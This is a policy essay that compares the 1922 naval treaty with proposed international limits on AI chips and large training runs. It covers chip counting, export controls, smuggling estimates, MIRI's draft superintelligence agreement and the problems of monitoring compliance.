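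The study's closest case to a limit on production equipment is the disarmament of Germany after the First World War. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods, and Allied inspectors had to distinguish general machinery from machinery meant for arms, such as lathes for gun barrels. They often could not, and the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors had to keep making surprise visits, which Germany accepted because it had lost the war.

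## AI chips and data centres

Vaynman and Volpe left computing hardware out of their main comparison, and the five tests drawn from the 1922 treaty are a better guide to it. The tests are whether outsiders can count the object, whether they can see it, whether they can get early warning of it, whether only a few producers make it, and whether it differs from civilian goods.

### Counting the chips

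An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and Nvidia had sold about half of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI.

Some chips are much more powerful than others, so a plain count means little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can do per second by the number Nvidia's H100 can do. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

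Epoch AI puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports. If the stock grew at the same rate in 2026, it now stands at about 55 million:

660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22 million, and 22 million × 2.5 = 55 million

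These figures are rough because chip companies do not consistently publish their sales. The top of Epoch AI's range for a given chip is typically about twice the bottom, whereas naval attachés were expected to count battleships much more accurately. But Nvidia and its suppliers know the true numbers, and a treaty could require them to declare what they sell, much as chemical firms declare their thiodiglycol.

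Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. About 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would therefore cover most of this computing power.

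Production is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading chips, whoever designs them. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest features, and one machine can weigh 165 tons. Huawei is the main exception. It builds its chips through a separate supply chain because American controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it accounted for roughly 6 per cent of the chips sold in 2025.

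AI chips have as few producers as battleships did, or fewer, which makes a treaty easier. But China, one of the two governments a treaty would most need, has a strong reason to build chip factories outside this small group.

### What outsiders can see

A single AI chip fits in a rucksack, but a data centre full of them is hard to hide. In mid-2026 the largest known site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI puts its power capacity at 1.1 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and its cost at $35 billion. By November, Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, had overtaken it. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

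Researchers without spies or inspectors can estimate the size of some AI data centres, even in China. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. But the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Governments presumably know more, because they have better satellites and can intercept messages, but outsiders cannot say how much more.

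An outsider who measures a site's power supply still has to guess which chips are inside. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. Two sites with the same power supply and cooling could therefore differ threefold in computing power. A warship's draught posed a similar problem, but the possible error here is much larger than the 30 per cent or so that a navy might have hidden.

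Other countries also get less warning of a data centre than of a battleship, which took about three years to build. xAI said it set up its first Colossus site in 122 days, inside a disused factory in Memphis. According to Epoch AI, the site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 five and a half months later. The New Carlisle site was farmland at the start of 2024 and had 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025.

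Chip factories take years to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. If a country without advanced chip factories left a treaty, it would have to build them, and its rivals would have years to respond. A country that already had such factories, or a stockpile of chips, could be ready within months.

### Telling chips apart and telling uses apart

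Whether an inspector can tell an AI chip from other chips is a separate question from whether anyone can tell a military use of an AI chip from a civilian one, but people who call AI hardware dual use often merge the two.

An inspector can usually recognise an AI chip. Leading AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the main processor, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts and may cost as much as a car, so they aren't used in everyday devices such as laptops. A laboratory can also measure how fast a chip runs. Powerful graphics cards are harder to classify. American export rules of 2023 covered the RTX 4090, an Nvidia card for video games, and Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for the Chinese market. Such disputes concern a small part of the computing power that matters.

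It is harder to tell what the chips are used for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that the big American technology companies rent out their chips, train and run their own models on them, and use them in products such as search and advertising. The companies do not disclose how much goes to each use. If an intelligence agency rented some of the same chips to analyse intercepted phone calls, the building would need no added guns, armour or antennas, and its electricity bill would look the same.

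Switching a data centre to military work can also be very quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, copying it takes little more than a minute:

1 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 100 billion bits per second = 80 seconds

Getting an AI model to run reliably on thousands of chips may take hours, whereas converting Japan's liners into warships took at least four months. Armies normally want secret work done on isolated networks by people with security clearances, which could add weeks or months, but they could skip much of that in an emergency.

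Commercial data centres already change users in a similar way. xAI built the first Colossus site for its own models, but a contract was enough to transfer the computing power to a competitor, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), SpaceX has begun renting capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google.

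A civilian data centre has none of the drawbacks that made the naval powers tolerate convertible liners, and it can do military work as well as one built for the purpose. The owner has to give up the civilian work that the reassigned chips were doing. Customers might notice the loss of service if a whole site switched at once, but they would probably not notice if the army took a twentieth of it.

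### How export controls define a chip

The best evidence on whether governments can count chips comes from the American controls on sales to China, which have covered advanced AI chips in general since October 2022. The rules rely mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

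Sellers soon designed chips to fit the rules, as naval architects had done with 10,000-ton cruisers.

| Date of rule | Main criterion | Chips on the permitted side |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed at a TPP of 4,800 if the chip also exchanges data with others at 600 gigabytes a second | Nvidia's A800 and H800, with links slowed to 400 |
| October 2023 | Link speed dropped; lower TPP limits added for chips that pack more performance into their area | Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below a limit of 2,400 |
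| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second | Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X |

The H800 matched the H100's speed at arithmetic but had slower links to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to the H800 by dropping the link criterion. Nvidia then made the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has faster memory than the H100. That suits it to inference, where the chip often spends more time fetching weights than multiplying them. China imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025.

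Treaty negotiators would have to choose a unit for measuring chips, and each government would prefer the one that gave its own chips the lowest count. Naval negotiators had a similar quarrel over whether fuel should count towards a ship's weight. An H20 chip counts as about 0.15 H100-equivalents, a measure of raw computing power that understates the chip's value for running finished models. The gap between raw computing power and usefulness is growing across the industry. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

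The 2026 rule also treats the chip and its use differently (Federal Register, 2026). It requires an independent laboratory to check the technical specifications of every shipment before it leaves the United States. A laboratory can measure memory speed, but not what users intend to do with the chips. To keep the chips away from forbidden users, including military ones, the rule relies on certifications and on the buyer's screening of its remote customers.

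### What smuggling shows about counting

Smugglers have moved many chips past these controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts with court cases and press reports about diverted chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then scales up that total to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The results, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI thinks that between 10 and 80 per cent of the diverted chips may have been discovered.

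The cases range from a student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company. Most of the cases have not been proven in court.

The Megaspeed case shows how an audit of chips might work. This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia's own check of the company's sites found equipment equivalent to some 86,000:

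136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 processors unaccounted for

Inspectors use the same arithmetic to check an ink maker's chemicals. It shows that goods are missing but not where they went, and the allegation that the missing chips went to China is unproven.

More recently, the chip analysts SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the ratio of power to computing in OpenAI's fleet. This is near the top of Epoch AI's range, but it probably covers most of an additional year.

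Export controls are a hard test of whether AI chips can be counted, because the Chinese government has not helped to enforce them and reselling the chips inside China is legal. Under a treaty, both governments would have agreed to the count, so private smuggling should shrink, but that is less reassuring if a government is itself smuggling chips.

Hidden chips are also more useful than hidden tonnage, because a navy could not combine hidden tonnage into an extra ship, whereas a buyer of smuggled chips can put a hundred shipments in one building. A building with 660,000 H100-equivalents would have more computing capacity than xAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing, though, it would need about a gigawatt, and foreign intelligence services would probably find it. If the chips were spread over 100 sites of about 10 megawatts each, the sites would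 look like ordinary data centres, but the chips would be harder to use together.

### The comparison with uranium

Advocates of strict limits on AI often point to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. Critics reply that AI and uranium have little in common. Uranium has two main bulk uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the mines, enrichment plants and reactors without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Chips have so many legitimate uses that, critics argue, nobody could strictly control the supply without intruding on the privacy and freedom of ordinary people and businesses. They also fear the power such a system would give whoever ran it.

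An inspector can measure how close a uranium sample is to the enrichment a bomb needs, usually around 90 per cent. AI chips have no equivalent measure, because an H100 is physically the same before and after it runs a targeting program.

The uranium system has had failures too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and that international inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. This suggests that inspectors are better at watching known sites than at finding hidden ones, as was also the case with Syria's chemical weapons.

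Supporters of a limit usually reply to critics that it need not cover every chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and the most advanced models need thousands of them. Governments would trace the chips through sales records, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers, then move the larger groups of them into monitored buildings, without affecting people who own gaming computers.

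The United States has already written a rule of this kind, though unilaterally. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s, worth roughly $26 million at the chip's launch price. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between two buildings. It also applies if a data centre first serves permitted customers and later switches to restricted ones.

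The rule depends on knowing who the customer is, which can be difficult. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. Even if the customer were correctly identified, the same threshold would apply to a Chinese hospital and a Chinese missile laboratory.

A limit on large concentrations of AI chips is a good answer to the critics' concern about how many people inspectors would have to deal with, because a few companies own most of the computing power. It does less to address their concern about privacy. OpenAI alone serves about a billion people from large data centres, so inspectors there would be close to many private conversations. The risk to privacy depends on whether inspectors only count the chips, which need not involve reading anyone's messages, or also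 examine what the chips are doing.

### What a national cap would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an American rule issued in January 2025, was the closest thing to a tonnage limit on chips. It would have given most countries outside a group of close American allies an allowance of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year would not have counted. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026.

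The January 2026 rule on China sets a ratio, as the 1922 naval treaty did. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. In 1922, Japan's allowance of capital ships was 60 per cent of the American one. Unlike China, Japan had agreed to its share, and the treaty also capped the American fleet.

If the United States and China agreed to freeze their stocks of AI chips at their end-2026 levels, the United States would keep about 40 million H100-equivalents (72 per cent of 55 million) and China about 5.5 million. If the American stock would otherwise have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, after one year the freeze would leave it about 60 million H100-equivalents smaller than it would have been.

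| End of year | American stock without a cap | With a cap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 million | 40 million | None |
| 2027 | 100 million | 40 million | 60 per cent |
| 2028 | 250 million | 40 million | 84 per cent |

Growth that fast may not last, because it requires power stations and memory factories as well as money. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the shortfall would be 33 per cent after one year and 56 per cent after two.

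Civilian users would bear almost all of a cut in AI chips, whereas they bore none of the cuts in battleships. No public figure exists for the share of AI chips used for military work, but if it were 5 per cent, civilians would bear 95 per cent of any cut that applied equally to military and civilian chips.

The research firm IDC put worldwide investment in AI infrastructure at $318 billion in 2025, a figure that Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes from the *New York Times*. If 72 per cent of that was American, a freeze would put about $230 billion of spending a year at stake, and probably much more by 2027. Some of that spending would continue, because chips wear out and need replacing. Investors would also keep the money they did not spend, so the real loss is the value that customers would have got above that cost, which nobody can measure yet. Within about two weeks of the narrower rule of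 November 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled, which gives a hint of the scale.

Several things would reduce the harm from a limit. Existing users would lose nothing on the first day. Better software would also let the same chips do more. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen at least ninefold a year, although part of that fall came from cheaper hardware. Makers of phones, cars and games consoles might gain, because demand for AI chips drove up the price of the memory they use in 2025. Some technology companies might not object to a limit that also bound their rivals. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that, by the third quarter of the year, the five largest would be investing more cash than their businesses brought in. Governments in a similar position in 1921 were glad of an excuse to stop building warships.

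The terms of a cap would matter as much as its level. A cap on the number of chips would be much looser than one on computing power, because chip performance has risen about 1.6-fold a year and owners could keep replacing old chips with better ones. A freeze would leave the United States with about seven times as much computing power as China, a far more unequal ratio than the one Japan came to resent. Washington would also be unlikely to accept equal caps of 20 million, which would mean switching off half of the American stock while China's nearly quadrupled.

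The draft treaty on superintelligence avoids this bargain by setting no national total. It mainly limits training, and companies could keep using large numbers of chips to run existing models under supervision.

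## Limits on large training runs

The same chips train new models and run finished ones, so a cap on chips restricts both. A cap on training would leave the chips in use and limit the compute used to train any one new model, so people looking for an AI counterpart to tonnage usually choose training compute.

Governments would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Developers can calculate training compute in advance, and compute roughly tracks ability because more of it allows a larger model and more data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. A large run also needs thousands of chips working together for weeks, so it is fairly visible.

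### How to count a run

An inspector can work out the size of a run in two ways. One starts from the model. Training data consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips perform about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the figures for two models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

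6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Both estimates are somewhat low because the formula leaves out any later rounds of training and the computation used to relate distant parts of a long text.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × usable operations per second × seconds

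An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. If it runs at 40 per cent of its peak, it does about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed, training V4-Pro would have taken about 2,800 H100s 100 days.

An inspector with both figures can compare how much computation a company's chips could have done with how much its declared model needed. If the chips could have done ten times as much as the model needed, the company has to explain what else they were doing.

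Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's ability. According to a September 2025 newsletter from Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than the older GPT-4.5. OpenAI started from a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the later training that refines a model. Tonnage was an imperfect guide to a warship's power too, and the negotiators of 1922 added a separate limit on gun size. For AI, there is no second measure as easy to check as gun size was.

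### The draft agreement of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a detailed cap on large training runs. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body.

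The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to declare it beforehand, hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site that inspectors monitor.

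The limit of 16 chips and the ban at 10²⁴ are meant to work together:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

MIRI's own figure is two years, because it assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed. On either assumption, someone with the largest unmonitored group of chips would need a great deal of patience to break the ban. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) is a much larger undertaking:

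10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million) ≈ 29,000 chips

At the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, those chips would cost some $900 million.

| Size of run in FLOP | Rule or example | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Declaration required above this | 18 days | 3 |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of existing models above this | 6 months | 29 |
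| 10²⁴ | Ban on all new runs above this | 5 years | 290 |
| 9.7 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48 years | 2,800 |
| 10²⁶ | A round number below the 2026 frontier | 500 years | 29,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, from xAI | 2,500 years | 145,000 |

Grok 4's training run is the largest in Epoch AI's summary of known runs, at 500 times the proposed limit. The leading models of 2026 may have used more compute, but their developers rarely publish the figures. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest of them used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two models, took more compute to train than the limit would allow.

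MIRI set the threshold low in case training methods improve, and describes its numbers as guesses. It cites the 1922 naval treaty as a precedent for a cap below what the parties already have. But the naval powers scrapped ships to meet their limits, whereas the draft lets companies keep running the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. In this respect the draft is more like the ten-year break in battleship building than the tonnage limits.

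The draft is unclear about who could block a medium-sized run. Its Article IV requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either government could stop the other's companies from training a model of 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's commentary on the article describes a duty to report such runs but no need for approval. Another version, on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, treats 30 days of silence from the inspectorate as consent, though the inspectorate can extend that period. Negotiators would have to settle this early, because a veto over a rival's industry matters far more than being told what the rival is doing.

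### A limit that ignores purpose

A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP breaks this cap whether the model is for an army or a bank, so an inspector doesn't need to know its purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly applied one limit to military and peaceful nuclear explosions. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Two years later they put the same limit on individual peaceful explosions, such as blasts for digging canals, because a country could otherwise have tested a larger weapon and called it a peaceful explosion.

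A cap on training therefore avoids the problem in step 2 of the dual-use argument, that with AI there is no military object to count. It does so by accepting one side of the dilemma in step 3, because the limit falls mostly on civilian developers.

The main loss would be new general models. Companies could not train successors to today's leading chat services and coding assistants, and researchers who hoped that a better general model would help them find drugs or materials would have to make do with existing ones. A company could still build a model with V4-Flash's 13 billion active parameters, but it would have to stop after about 12.8 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion:

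10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 13 billion) ≈ 12.8 trillion tokens

Existing models would also become outdated. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would let DeepSeek train V4-Pro on another 340 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the amount it was originally trained on. That is plenty to teach the model about recent events, but too little for a major rebuild.

To reduce these losses, the draft allows exemptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exempt run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The exemptions make a system's purpose matter again, but inspectors would have to separate narrow systems from general ones, which is easier than separating civilian systems from military ones. They could identify a driving model from its training data if it was trained only on driving video, even if an army later installed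 it in a supply lorry.

MIRI's draft would allow the army's lorry because its target is superintelligence. It would also leave many AI weapons unrestricted. A program that identifies vehicles in drone footage can be trained with far less than 10²² FLOP, and nobody would have to declare it. Armed forces could also keep using existing general models. A cap on training avoids the dual-use question only for dangers that very large models pose regardless of who owns them, so it would do little for governments worried about autonomous drones.

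### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

A 35,000-ton battleship of 1936 was better than one of 1922, but not a hundred times better. Training methods have improved much faster than ship design. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what once took 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ

Governments that wanted to hold ability constant would have to lower the threshold to 10²⁴ ÷ *g*ᵗ.

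Estimates of *g* vary widely. MIRI's draft uses a threefold gain per year, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates close to that, in which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess has risen to tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho adds that this guess might change from day to day.

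At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how fast developers have reduced the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new model designs in small experiments. Ho calculates that its results imply a gain of about 2.23-fold a year for runs of around 10²³ FLOP.

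| Yearly gain | Where the estimate comes from | Threshold needed after three years | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches one that was 500 times larger at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 9 × 10²² | 7.7 |
| 3-fold | The draft agreement | 3.7 × 10²² | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10²¹ | 2.7 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's high estimate | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 |

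Grok 4 was trained with 500 times as much compute as the ban allows. If training efficiency keeps improving at Ho's best-guess rate, in under three years a legal run could produce a model as capable as Grok 4. To prevent that, governments would have to lower the threshold to 10²¹ FLOP. Because 16 H100s can reach that threshold in two days, inspectors would then have to monitor small offices.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which appeared three months after the report on V4, describes a recent example of such progress. DeepSeek changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and found that adjusting some groups of parameters separately outperformed the standard method of adjusting them all together. The new model also keeps 196 billion parameters in tables that it looks up as needed, which adds memory but very little of the arithmetic that an inspector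 would count.

MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Its draft covers research on better training methods for general models, ways of training outside monitored sites, new kinds of AI beyond machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. An international office would decide which of this work to ban and which to supervise. Inspectors could interview researchers, place auditors in companies and keep track of where former AI researchers work. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. But it would intrude much further into people's lives than any naval treaty did.

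A less drastic reply is that a cap on scale may itself slow the improvement in methods, because many of the measured gains appear to grow with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. In Ho's account of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a more than 20,000-fold gain. If the pattern is general, developers confined to small runs would gain less from new methods.

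This is encouraging for a cap, but the evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and everything above that is extrapolation. It also doesn't cover gains from better data, such as those from distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to teach a small one. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The draft leaves large models in service, so they could still be used as teachers. Its list of approved techniques could exclude distillation from medium-sized runs, but nobody would check runs below 10²² FLOP.

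### Computing after training

A trained model can often do better if it works on a question for longer, which developers call inference-time scaling. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this improves a model's abilities after training has ended. A limit on training compute does not count the compute used this way.

The quantities involved are tiny beside a training run. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so V4-Pro needs roughly 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If it spends ten million tokens on one hard problem, which is as much text as a hundred novels, the total is:

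2 × 49 billion × 10 million ≈ 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is a millionth of the proposed training limit. The price of reaching a given test score is also falling five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

MIRI accepts in its draft that once a model is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control inference as well, and that such controls would be more intrusive. It left these controls out because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much on their own.

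That judgement now looks wrong. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8 per cent a year later. Epoch AI takes the rise as a sign of help from AI. In April 2026, as Dodge and Hochberg recount, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across the major operating systems and browsers. A ban on new training would leave both kinds of model in use.

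A training cap would still stop companies from combining longer thinking with ever larger models, and today's gains come from doing both. It would also be easier to check, because with 2025 methods, chips that train a model have to exchange far more data than chips that run one. Inspectors could therefore have a data centre fitted with slow network links, which would let it answer customers' questions but make it nearly useless for large-scale training. Nobody would have to read the questions to enforce this restriction, but it would not show what customers were using the answers for.

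### Runs spread over several sites

A government that wanted to break the ban secretly could divide the chips into groups too small to monitor. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP over 100 days needs about 290 H100s, or 18 groups of 16, at a cost of about $9 million. Epoch AI already expects that developers may spread training over more clusters for commercial reasons.

The draft counts chips that work together as one group, wherever they are, so splitting a large training run across sites to avoid the limit is illegal. Enforcing this depends on finding the sites. MIRI thinks that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects real difficulty below 100.

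Slow connections are the main physical obstacle. A model in training updates its parameters after each batch of data, and the separate sites have to share their corrections. Suppose the sites are training a model the size of V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters at 16 bits each, over links of 25 gigabits a second:

284 billion × 16 ÷ 25 billion ≈ 180 seconds per update

At DeepSeek's batch size, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 170,000 updates, so the sites would spend almost a year just exchanging data. If they could exchange data only once every 100 updates without harming the model, this would take about four days. This is why the draft restricts research on decentralised training.

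Even a successful violation of this size would at first matter as little as a few hundred extra tons on a cruiser, because the resulting model would be weaker than dozens that everyone could still legally use. To get ahead, a country would have to exceed the largest existing training runs. Just matching Grok 4's run in 100 days would take 145,000 H100s, either split into more than 9,000 hidden groups of 16 or housed in one enormous building.

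That safety margin depends on the limits on research. If methods improved tenfold a year for three years, the number of chips needed would fall from 145,000 to 145. A training cap with no control over methods might be easy to check when it came into force and almost impossible to check a few years later.

### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any AI treaty. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party could make sure that nobody enforced it in China. They think China favours arms control partly because it is behind in general models and the hardware to run them, and so gains if everyone else slows down. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations of later agreements as precedents. In their view, chips, models, talent and electricity can't be inspected or capped.

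Dodge and Hochberg's claim about ceilings is too broad. A limit on training compute counts chips multiplied by time, and a run on the scale of Grok 4 needs a site that satellites can find. The draft would put American inspectors inside Chinese data centres, where they could refuse permission for a run, and let them make surprise visits elsewhere, so it does not rely on Chinese courts. China would have the same rights in the United States. If China complied, a freeze would also preserve the American lead that Dodge and Hochberg want to protect, because the best existing models would stay in use.

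The German precedent points to a different weakness, which is enforcement. By their own account, other governments knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to act, so better monitoring would not have helped. MIRI's draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, measures to disrupt a dangerous project, but governments could still choose not to use them.

An open violation would leave little time to decide. The largest known data centre has the power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If its owner expelled the inspectors, restored any slow network links and turned every chip to training, it could in theory complete a run the size of Grok 4 in about ten days:

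5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.5 million × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 830,000 seconds

A country that left the 1922 treaty had to give two years' notice and then spend years building warships. MIRI acknowledges that its draft leaves the world with a short warning time. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but people would then lose the services that run on existing models. MIRI chose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors.

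### What inspectors would learn

The case for trusting a cap thus depends on close and constant monitoring, which Daley argues creates a problem of its own. Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China that is milder than MIRI's. Each country could train whatever it liked but would have to declare its largest runs in advance and let the other monitor them, so that neither was taken by surprise.

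A monitor checking a declaration might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what for. The answers could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret work. Even totals alone, reported over time, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. AI makes this worse, because software that is good at spotting forbidden runs is also good at inferring other things from the same data. A government also has to consider what future software might reveal from the records it hands over today.

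Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying releases less information, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Negotiators faced a similar problem in the nuclear test talks of 1963. Instruments of the time could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each government had to decide how much doubt to accept. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

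Daley proposes monitoring systems that report only the answer to the agreed question and let the inspected country check what they collect. A data centre might produce a cryptographic proof that no training run exceeded the threshold, without disclosing the model or the data. Researchers have reduced leaks of extra information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a hostile government. Daley also suggests that both countries test the systems together before they take up negotiating positions.

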